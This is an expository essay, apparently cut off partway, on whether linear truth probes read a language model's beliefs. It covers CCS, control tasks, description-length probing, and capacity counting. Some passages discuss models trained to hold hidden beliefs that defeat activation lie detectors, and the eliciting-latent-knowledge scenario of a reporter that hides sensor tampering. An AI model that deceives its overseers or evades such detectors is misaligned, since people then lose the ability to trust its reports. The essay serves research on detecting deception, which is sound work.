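# Does restricting truth probes to linear maps isolate a language model's beliefs?

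## What is a linear truth probe, and what would it mean to isolate a belief?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a language model and predicts whether text the model has just processed is true. Researchers build them because a model's output is an unreliable guide to what the model has worked out. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) gives two reasons for this: a model trained to imitate people will reproduce their misconceptions, and one trained to produce answers that people rate highly may make errors that the raters can't catch. If the model still keeps track of what is true internally, a probe might recover that information.

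Many truth probes are linear, meaning they only add up the model's internal activations with fixed weights. Researchers use them partly because they hope that a probe too simple to work out answers itself must be picking up what the model believes. But such a probe can still pick up something other than the model's belief.

### From text to a vector

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model assigns each token a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from other tokens (in most current models, only earlier ones), and a small neural network then transforms each vector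 separately. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features as it passes through the layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, written φ(x) for an input text x.

Most truth probes read activations at the last token because, when attention runs only forward, no other position can have received information from the whole text. Burns and colleagues used the last token in the last layer by default. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used an experiment to choose where to read. They ran a model on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada and the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, copied activations one at a time from the first run into the second, and recorded how far each copy moved the model towards answering "TRUE". Activations at the end of the statement, including the full stop, affected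 the answer, so for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 they read the full stop at layer 15. When they read the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped by word, with statements ending in "China" close together whether true or false.

How well a linear probe works also depends on the surrounding prompt. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear readout for whether a proposed answer is correct. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The score was 0.741 at the end of the proposed answer and 0.812 after the prompt had gone on to ask whether the answer was correct. Burns and colleagues had already said that their own method requires the model to be able to evaluate the truth of an input and to actually be doing so.

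### The probe

A linear probe computes

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each entry of the activation φ(x), and θ·φ(x) is the sum of those entries, each multiplied by its weight. The constant b is added to this sum, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. With a toy activation (2, 1), weights (1, −0.5) and b = −0.2, θ·φ(x) + b is 1.3 and the probe outputs about 0.79. An output above 0.5 counts as "true". The output depends on how far the activation lies along θ, the truth direction, and not on anything perpendicular to it.

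Neuroscientists use essentially the same tool on brain scans, as Keller and Eisenmann point out. A scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas a language model's activations are available exactly. A feature is linearly represented if some linear probe can read it accurately on new data, but the model may not use it.

### Four ways to find θ

The most common way to fit the probe is logistic regression. A researcher collects statements labeled true or false and adjusts θ and b until the probe gives the labels the highest possible probability. Marks and Tegmark pointed out that the resulting θ can separate true statements from false ones well without following the direction in which truth moves the activation. For example, suppose that activations have two entries, that truth adds +1 or −1 to the first entry, and that some unrelated feature adds a varying amount t to both.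 True statements then sit at (1 + t, t) and false ones at (−1 + t, t). Subtracting the second entry from the first gives 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. If t varies widely, logistic regression therefore finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels the unrelated feature, although truth moves the activation along (1, 0).

The difference of class means avoids this. It is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. In the example it equals (2, 0), provided that t has the same average in both classes. A probe that uses only this direction is less accurate, because it mislabels every true statement whose t is below −1. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. For test data from the same distribution, they correct the boundary with the covariance matrix Σ of the activations within each class, using σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x)), which under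 certain assumptions recovers the logistic-regression direction. Jang and colleagues also chose class means, because more finely tuned probes transferred worse from one answer format to another.

Both of these need labels. The other two methods replace labels with contrast pairs. A contrast pair is the same question written twice with opposite answers: x⁺ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ is "Are cats mammals? No". The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one text is true and the other false. To get rid of the difference in wording, Burns and colleagues centre the two halves separately: they subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and the mean of all the "No" activations from each "No" activation. (They also rescale the results, a step they found less essential.)

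In a simplified model, each activation is the sum of a part for the question, a part +v or −v for the word "Yes" or "No", and a part +t or −t for true or false, where v and t are now vectors. If the right answer is "Yes" half the time, the truth parts cancel in the mean of the "Yes" activations, so centring removes v but not t. Subtracting the centred "No" activation from the centred "Yes" activation then cancels the question's content and leaves +2t or −2t.

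Taking the top principal component relies on this. It finds the direction along which the differences vary most and sorts the questions by which side of zero they fall on. But nothing in the derivation is specific to truth. Suppose each text also mentions what Alice thinks the answer is, with her answer chosen at random. Agreement with Alice then flips between the two halves just as truth does, and it contributes +2a or −2a to the difference. The method returns whichever of t and a is longer if they are perpendicular, and a mixture if they are not. A feature is prominent (many papers say "salient") if the activations vary strongly along its direction, and this method finds the most prominent one by construction.

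Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, is the method that Burns and colleagues put forward as exploiting something particular to truth. Write p⁺ and p⁻ for the probe's outputs on the two centred halves of a pair. If they are probabilities of being true, they should add up to one, which gives the consistency loss:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

A probe could satisfy this by always answering 0.5, so there is also a confidence loss:

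min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The CCS loss is the sum of the consistency and confidence losses, averaged over all pairs, and training searches for the θ and b that make it small. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Both terms are needed, because a pair at 0.5 and 0.5 has no consistency loss but a confidence loss of 0.25, while a pair at 0 and 0 has no confidence loss but a consistency loss of 1. Since p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are rarely equal, the final prediction is their average, which in the first example is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, a fairly confident "Yes".

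If the outputs are swapped, so that p⁺ = 0.2 and p⁻ = 0.9, the loss is still 0.05 but the prediction becomes 0.15. CCS therefore sorts questions into two groups without determining which group is "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment scored higher on the test set, which made small use of labels in the evaluation, and sketched how to avoid this by checking the truth of conjunctions. A more worrying problem is that, without centring, a probe that outputs 1 for every text ending in "Yes" and 0 for every text ending in "No" reaches a loss of zero without learning anything about any question. Centring rules out that one solution, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the problem is general.

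### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, ranging from film reviews to common-sense reasoning, with about nine prompt wordings per dataset. Their baseline was calibrated zero-shot prompting, in which the model answers the question and the experimenter sets the threshold so that the answers split evenly. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy against the baseline's 67.2%, and its results varied about half as much across prompt wordings. Logistic regression with labels, which they treated as a ceiling, reached 83.7%. These averages leave out the model T0, whose training had covered nine of the ten datasets.

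CCS could match or beat a model's own answers without using labels, a striking result at the time, but its gains were uneven. Compared with zero-shot, it scored 12.7 points higher on T5 and 1.7 points higher on UnifiedQA, but 2.2 points lower on RoBERTa. T5 alone accounts for more than half of the average improvement. On GPT-J, the only one of the six models with the left-to-right design of today's chat models, CCS reached 61.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The top principal component, which makes no use of consistency beyond the pairs themselves, averaged 70.1%, about one point below CCS, so most of CCS's accuracy evidently came from the contrast pairs.

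The result most relevant to belief came from a test with a misleading prefix. Burns and colleagues put absurdly wrong answers before each question (telescopes work by eye beams, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon), hoping a model would answer wrongly while "knowing" better inside. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

I would not be right to lean on this heavily, and its designers did not.

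The prefix had little effect on most of the other models. According to a footnote, a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect as the original one, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was unfamiliar, not because it was imitating falsehoods. CCS held up in UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% in the decoder, which produces the output. The test shows that some activations can contain the right answer when the output is wrong. Burns and colleagues did not test any model that was actively lying.

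### Four things a probe might read

A direction that separates right answers from wrong ones could be tracking what is actually true, what people think, what a character in the text thinks, or what the model itself holds to be true. A readout that tracks what people think is a human simulator. A model needs to track a character's opinions to predict what that character will say next. The table gives four invented cases in which we stipulate the model's own view.

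| Statement and setting | True? | Do most people think so? | Does the character think so? | Does the model hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known fact, stated by an ordinary speaker | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A well-known fact, with a speaker who always answers wrongly | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A popular myth that the model has seen through, repeated by the speaker | no | yes | yes | no |
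| A popular myth that the model has absorbed, denied by the speaker | no | yes | no | yes |

Test sets consist largely of cases like the top row, where a probe would score perfectly under any of the four readings. Marks and Tegmark deliberately used simple, uncontroversial statements, and they concede that they cannot tell truth from "commonly believed". Labels do not solve this problem, because they record what the labeller thinks is true. Farquhar and colleagues observe that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what the model knows.

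The bottom row matters most for isolating beliefs. In these cases, a probe of the model's belief should give the wrong answer. A probe that stays accurate is either detecting something other than belief or computing the truth from evidence that the model has not combined. Limiting the probe's power could address only the second possibility.

### Whether there are beliefs to find

Some researchers doubt that the fourth column has any content, usually arguing that a language model only predicts the next token and so does not really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track truth in some domains. Keller and Eisenmann make a similar reply, which shows that a model could have beliefs but not that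 any model does.

The behavioural evidence has become stronger. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, calls the attribution of beliefs to models a matter of debate, but reports that larger models more often pass checks on the consistency of their stated beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of which was screening patients for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For the most capable models, this number ranked 80 to 95% of comparisons correctly, but it did much worse for weaker models.

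This counts as evidence of belief on the interpretationist view, which holds that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. But this evidence does not locate the belief in any activation. Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred beliefs shift as a model reasons, which makes it unclear whether a belief belongs to the model itself, to one conversation or to a persona.

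Reading beliefs from a model's activations has been less successful. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Activation probes that had detected lies models were instructed to tell were much less accurate on these models. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

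### Standards for a belief

Farquhar and colleagues set the philosophical dispute aside and look for whatever makes a model's predictions consistently successful. That is reasonable for engineering, but we need a criterion for belief before we can claim to have isolated one. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires the readout to be mostly right on questions we would expect the model to answer correctly from what it knows. True beliefs can explain a model's good performance only if the model has many of them. However, the usable questions have settled answers, and on those questions truth coincides with the other properties a probe might track. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-tested a probe by Azaria and Mitchell that scored above 80% on common facts. Its accuracy dropped to between 40 and 60% when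 the data included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

To be coherent, a probe should give a statement and its negation opposite values, give a paraphrase the same value as the original, and also work on compound sentences. Researchers can check this without knowing which statements are true, which makes CCS possible. But what most Westerners believe is also roughly coherent, so coherence alone cannot identify the model's belief.

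Uniformity requires one way of decoding to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this requirement on practical grounds, arguing that a probe that needs refitting for every topic cannot be used on questions whose answers nobody knows. Marks and Tegmark found a clear failure of uniformity in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, where the directions representing truth were opposite for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter version, the two directions aligned.

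Use requires the model to draw on the representation as one draws on a belief when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by changing the activation along θ and checking whether the answers change accordingly. It is hard to know what change to expect, because an honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from accurate beliefs but act on them differently. Showing that the model uses the feature in some way is also not enough, because a model that predicts internet text has good reason to use features that represent what various groups of people believe.

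The methods for finding θ optimise for only some of these standards. Logistic regression and class means are designed for accuracy, and CCS is designed for a narrow form of coherence. Applying a single θ to a new topic tests its uniformity. None of the four methods optimises for use, and making the probe linear does not add that requirement.

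## Why would limiting a probe to linear maps help?

Suppose a model reads "3 + 4 = 7" and its activation stores only the three numbers a, b and c, each as the value of one entry. The model has not checked the sum, but a probe with one small hidden layer can. Two hidden units are enough to compute the gap |a + b − c|, and a threshold on the gap separates right sums from wrong ones. After training on labelled sums, that probe could be almost perfect, and all of its accuracy would come from the probe's own arithmetic.

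A linear probe can't do this. As the claimed answer goes from 6 to 7 to 8, a weighted sum of the entries moves steadily in one direction or stays the same, so no threshold can separate 7 from both 6 and 8. If a linear probe picks out the correct sums, the activation must hold something beyond those three numbers, and the model must have done some of the checking. A probe's success is therefore stronger evidence about the model when the probe can work out less by itself. Real models store numbers in messier ways, so this example is the best case for the linear limit.

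### Separating the model's work from the probe's

The argument predates truth probes. It comes from research on whether language models represent grammar, in which probes predicted properties such as parts of speech. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe shows that the model encodes grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. They point out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

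Their remedy is a control task, which keeps the inputs and the set of possible labels but assigns the labels at random. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 parts of speech in their data, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. "Dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Nothing about grammar predicts these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and recalling its tag. Selectivity compares the two tasks:

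selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They ran the comparison on activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, with these results (in %, and percentage points for selectivity):

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
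| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With the default settings, the hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on real grammar and by 21.6 points on nonsense, which is a good reason to distrust it. Dropout, then the usual way to restrain a probe, did little to help, but shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity considerably with almost no loss of accuracy.

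The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the hidden-layer probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular label. Hewitt and Liang guess that the flexible probe detected a plural ending and a proper noun separately, then combined them itself to produce the wrong label. If so, this is a small, real example of the kind of computation that limiting a probe to linear maps should prevent.

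The table also shows that a linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags, which took a lot of memorising and is a reason not to trust linear probes too much. (The next section covers how many arbitrary labellings a linear probe can fit.) Restricting the probe also lowered accuracy when the task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, reached 89.0%, while probes with one and two hidden layers reached 92.3% and 93.9%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that ELMo holds some information about sentence structure that the simpler probe can't reach.

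Control tasks assume that the activations do not already carry the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a result that casts doubt on this assumption. A probe that works through prompts scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The activations do carry word identity, which determines the random tag when tags are assigned by word. So a high control score can reflect how easily the probe reads the word, as well as how much it can memorise.

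### Pricing the probe instead of forbidding it

Accuracy leaves out how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed to count that work in bits. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as short a message as possible. If both of them have a probe that assigns probability p to each correct label, she can send all n labels in

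−Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | φ(xᵢ)) bits,

where yᵢ is the label of text xᵢ. A label to which the probe gives probability 0.5 costs one bit, and a label to which it gives 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. But Bob does not have the probe, so Alice must pay for that too. The description length is the total:

L = L(θ) − Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | φ(xᵢ))

Here L(θ) is the number of bits needed to send the probe's weights. Sending every weight at full precision would use more bits than necessary, so Voita and Titov let the weights be uncertain. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over weights, training produces a distribution β, and the code length for the probe becomes KL(β‖α), which measures how far β is from α. A weight adds very little to this length if it can take almost any value without making the probe's predictions worse. The second term becomes an average over weights drawn from β.

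Their other method, the online code, sends no weights at all. Alice sends the first t₁ labels plainly, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, Alice uses it to encode the next block, both retrain on everything so far, and so on:

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(block i + 1 | its activations),

where θᵢ are the weights after training on the first i blocks. The message is short if the probe picks up the pattern from few examples. The two methods gave similar results in their experiments.

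Voita and Titov reran the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's lowest layer, this probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. The description length was still shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits compared with 267 for the random ones. One layer up, it was 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Of ten probe designs tested on the lowest layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none had a shorter description length for them.

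This result supports the reasoning behind the linear limit but makes the limit itself look less special, because a flexible probe did no harm once its flexibility was penalized. Restricting a probe to linear maps is one crude way to limit its flexibility.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the limit and build a definition of information around it. Let V be the family of probes that an observer may use. The uncertainty that remains about a label Y after seeing X is the smallest average loss that any probe in V can reach:

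H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)],

where f[X](Y) is the probability that probe f gives to the correct label. Usable information is the drop in uncertainty compared with seeing nothing, written ∅:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it is the information that a linear probe can read. Their example is an encrypted message about an opponent's plans. The message has high mutual information with the plans because unlimited computation would decrypt it, but a reader without the key can't use any of that information. Decryption makes it usable. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly describes good features as making existing information more usable without creating new information.

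Small families also have a statistical advantage. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error in estimating usable information from a finite sample, and the bound grows with the capacity of V. This is a practical reason to keep a truth probe simple when there are only a few hundred labelled statements.

### An objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that restricting probes is a mistake. On their view, to ask how much an activation R tells us about a label T is to ask for their mutual information, I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R). Nobody can compute that directly, but the average loss H_q(T|R) of any probe q gives a lower bound:

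I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" argues that researchers should always use the best probe available, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter bound on the information in a representation. It rejects the worry that a probe has "just learned the task", because information theory does not distinguish learning the task from finding the information. The paper also objects to selectivity. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though much of knowing a language is memorising words.

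The argument is valid, but it would also make it pointless to look for grammar inside a language model, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers. The activations then determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. By this measure, a language model adds no information to the plain text.

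Mutual information can't distinguish a model that has worked out whether a statement is true from one that has only read it, which is the distinction a truth probe is meant to draw. For example, "Every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes" is an unproved conjecture, but its wording determines whether it is true. Any model whose activations preserve the wording would therefore have complete information about the answer.

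The reply to the objection is that ease of extraction is what matters. Pimentel and colleagues largely accept this. They ask later researchers to define ease of extraction properly, and they warn that the number of layers in a probe is a poor measure of it, since a single hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded region if it is wide enough. They needed the concept to explain their own experiments, which compared BERT, an early transformer language model, with word vectors that ignore context, on parts of speech in eleven languages. BERT can't in theory carry less information than those vectors, but their estimate of the information was lower for BERT in six languages because some of it was hard to learn from limited data.

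One reason to measure ease for a linear map in particular is that the model's own layers start with linear maps. Apart from a rescaling step, both attention and the small neural network in each layer begin by multiplying the activation by a matrix, which means taking many weighted sums at once. The next layer can therefore read a linearly represented feature in one step. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes a similar hope that a simple probe is less likely than a complex one to pick up signals that the model itself does not use. He also stresses that probing is correlational.

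### Why a model might make truth linear

Limiting a probe to linear maps can help only if models tend to represent truth linearly. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect that they do. False claims tend to appear together. In a corpus of news articles labeled for which events happened, about 2.1% of event mentions were definitely false, but two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the rest of the text better.

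They tested this on a small artificial dataset. Each training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects (such as "the capital of France") and y and y′ are attributes (such as "Paris"). With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Someone who has seen only x′ should assign a probability of about ρ to its correct attribute. Someone who has also checked whether y is correct for x knows whether to expect the correct attribute for x′ or a random one. With many attributes, this knowledge reduces the average loss in predicting y′ by H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits per example, which is a full bit at ρ = 0.5 and only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

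Even that small saving was enough to make true and false sequences linearly separable. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer at ρ = 0.99 with 512 subjects and 512 attributes. In the first phase, which took about 1,000 batches, the model memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute whether or not the first pair was true. The second phase came after about 7,500 batches, when a linear probe suddenly became able to separate true sequences from false ones. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute on false sequences. A higher ρ delayed the second phase, which never occurred when the training data contained no false examples.

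The model learns vectors for a subject and its correct attribute that point in roughly opposite directions, and attention averages the two. They nearly cancel in a true pair but leave a remainder in a false one. A simplified activation might have two entries, the remainder and a constant 1, with true pairs at (0, 1) and false ones at (3, 1) or (−3, 1). A linear probe fails here, as it did on 6, 7 and 8, because false pairs lie on both sides of the true ones. The model then normalises each vector by dividing it by its length. True pairs stay at (0, 1) and false ones move to about (±0.95, 0.32), so a threshold on the second entry separates them.

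Ravfogel and colleagues saw this in their trained model, where linear probes did no better than guessing the majority class before normalisation but succeeded after it. This also illustrates the reply to Pimentel and colleagues. Normalising a vector can't add information about truth, but it can make the information already there usable by a linear probe. Here the model performed that nonlinear step itself.

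The pattern carried over to small transformers trained on simple English facts, one type of fact at a time. In the pretrained Llama 3 8B, linear probes separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers. A statement's correct ending was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the class means to the activations tended to raise the probability of the correct ending again. This last result is some evidence that the model uses that difference, and the previous section set use as a standard for belief.

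The toy model, however, encodes whether a pair matches the attribute that is frequent in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues explicitly define truth this way, and they present their mechanism as one of possibly several. Frequency is the only evidence their model gets, so truth, majority opinion and the model's own view always coincide in their setup, but they can differ in real text. If a myth appears in most documents and a model has nonetheless learned that it is false, this account doesn't predict which side of the line the myth would fall on.

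### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores a similar hope, that simplicity will lead a readout to the model's own view, in a harder version of the problem. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. A predictor takes in camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a robber take the diamond and leave a convincing picture in front of the lens. To predict that picture, the predictor must in some sense keep track of the tampering. A second component, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on easy scenes where they are sure of the answer.

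Two different reporters do well on such scenes. A direct translator converts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so their training loss is the same. They differ on the faked picture, where the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who supply the labels sometimes make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

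Since both reporters fit the data, one can try to prefer the simpler one. The reasoning is similar to that for linear probes. The predictor has already done the hard inference, so a translator only needs to look up the result, whereas a simulator must reproduce a human's whole train of thought. A penalty on complexity should therefore select the translator.

Limiting a probe to simple maps might select the human simulator instead. The length of a translation depends on how far apart the two sets of concepts are. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, the predictor stores what is at every point in space, while the human thinks in terms of "inside the robber's pack". A short loop over locations translates between the two. But if the predictor's concepts did not map neatly onto ours, the translation could be very long, while the simulator would stay the same length. The Alignment Research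 Center's *ELK prize results* discusses cases where the simulator is much simpler and faster. In those cases, even rewarding varied answers fails, because a reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick among the scenes a person would consider possible. *Prizes for ELK proposals* raises the more general concern that searching for any mapping between the AI's picture of the world and ours may just return the human simulator.

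Limiting a probe to linear maps stops it from simulating human reasoning itself, because a weighted sum can't carry out that reasoning. But a language model already tracks people's opinions in order to predict their text, and if it represents those opinions linearly, the probe can read them without simulating anything. A direction for "people would say this is true" is then as simple as a direction for "this is true", since each has one weight per entry. The first direction also fits the labels better where they contain human errors.

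### Computing the answer and choosing the belief

The linear limit could support two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a linear probe can't compute the answer itself, so any feature it detects must already be easy to extract from the activation. The arguments above support this claim fairly well, apart from the memorising that Hewitt and Liang found. The second is that, among all the easily extracted features, a linear probe will detect the model's belief. The arguments give almost no support for this claim. At most, Ravfogel and colleagues show that one of these features may resemble truth.

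An example with invented numbers shows the gap. Suppose we have 1,000 activations from statements of various facts, each fact in several wordings. Half of the statements are true, and half are about places and the rest about people. A coin flip also gives each fact a random label that all of its wordings share. On new wordings, suppose the best linear probe gets 90% right on truth, 99% on topic and 60% on the random labels, and always gives its answer a probability equal to that accuracy (0.9 for truth, and so on). Its weights take 150 bits to send for truth, 50 for topic and 300 for the random labels. Without a probe, each set of labels takes 1,000 bits to send.

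| Labelling (invented numbers) | Accuracy | Selectivity | Description length | Usable information per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 90% | 30 points | 469 + 150 = 619 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Place or person | 99% | 39 points | 81 + 50 = 131 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Random | 60% | 0 points | 971 + 300 = 1,271 bits | 0.03 bits |

All three measures correctly reject the random labels. Selectivity is zero, there is almost no usable information, and Alice would do better to send the labels directly than to use the probe. But all three also rank topic above truth, because they measure how easily a probe can read a labelling, and topic happens to be easier to read. The numbers could be exactly the same if the topic label were "what most people think" instead of "place or person".

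Truth labels do not automatically fix this. Suppose that most true statements in the training set are about places and most false ones are about people, so that topic and truth agree in 95% of cases. A probe that reads only topic then gets about 94% of the truth labels right, four percentage points more than a probe that reads truth. The topic probe also has high selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats as a sign that the activations encode the target property. That inference would be misleading here, because the same probe's accuracy drops to 50% on a test set where topic and truth are unrelated.

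Something like this may have happened with ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on its first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probes used it as a shortcut to the part of speech. If they are right, restricting the probes to linear maps did not prevent the shortcut.

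A researcher who suspects that a probe uses a particular shortcut can design a control to test for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled version in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position. This control was possible because each state's position is known. To run the same control on belief and popular opinion, a researcher would need cases where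 the two differ and labels for what the model believes in them, but the probe was supposed to supply those labels.

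## How many answers can a linear probe fit to the same activations?

In the earlier example, a linear probe could not check sums because the activation held only three numbers. Real activations have thousands of entries, and a linear probe has an adjustable weight for each one. Probe capacity, the number of different labellings of the same activations that a family of probes can fit, grows very fast with the number of entries. A probe that is too simple to check a sum may still have enough weights to memorise the answers to several hundred sums.

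### Four points and a line

A labelling marks each statement in a set as true or false, so N statements have 2^N labellings. If the activations for four statements lie at the corners of a square, a straight line can produce 14 of the 16 labellings. It can leave all four corners on one side (2 labellings), cut off a single corner (8), or split the square into two neighbouring pairs (4). The remaining two are the exclusive-or labellings, which group diagonally opposite corners together. With the corners at (±1, ±1), the label depends on whether the two coordinates have different signs.

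Adding a third dimension can let a linear probe fit the exclusive-or and its negation. If the third coordinate is the product of the first two, it equals 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and −1 at the other two corners, so a threshold on it gives the exclusive-or. But if the third coordinate only copies the first, the four points still lie in a plane and the probe can't fit any more labelings than before.

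Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the general count, which others had proved in various forms before him. For N points in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a linear probe with a constant b can produce is

C(N, d) = 2 × [B(N − 1, 0) + B(N − 1, 1) + … + B(N − 1, d)],

where B(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m, and is zero if k is larger than m. The points must be in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane if d is at least 3, and so on. Four points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, and four points in three dimensions give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16.

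The proof in Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adds one point at a time. Suppose some line separates the existing points as their labels require. If one such line also passes through the new point, shifting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields only one. Forcing the line through a fixed point uses up one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that double is the count for one dimension fewer:

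C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

A fifth point in the plane therefore brings the total to 14 + 8 = 22, out of 32 possible labelings. Applying the rule repeatedly gives Cover's sum.

### The size of a real activation

When N is at most d + 1, the sum contains every possible term and equals 2^N, so a linear probe can fit every labelling. We can also see this by setting θ·φ(x) + b to a chosen value on each of the N statements. This gives N equations in d + 1 unknowns, and if the equations are independent, they have a solution whatever values we choose. 37steps' *Curse of dimensionality* gives a geometric version, in which 100 objects in a 100-dimensional space all lie on one flat surface, and tilting that surface slightly can put each object on the side its label requires.

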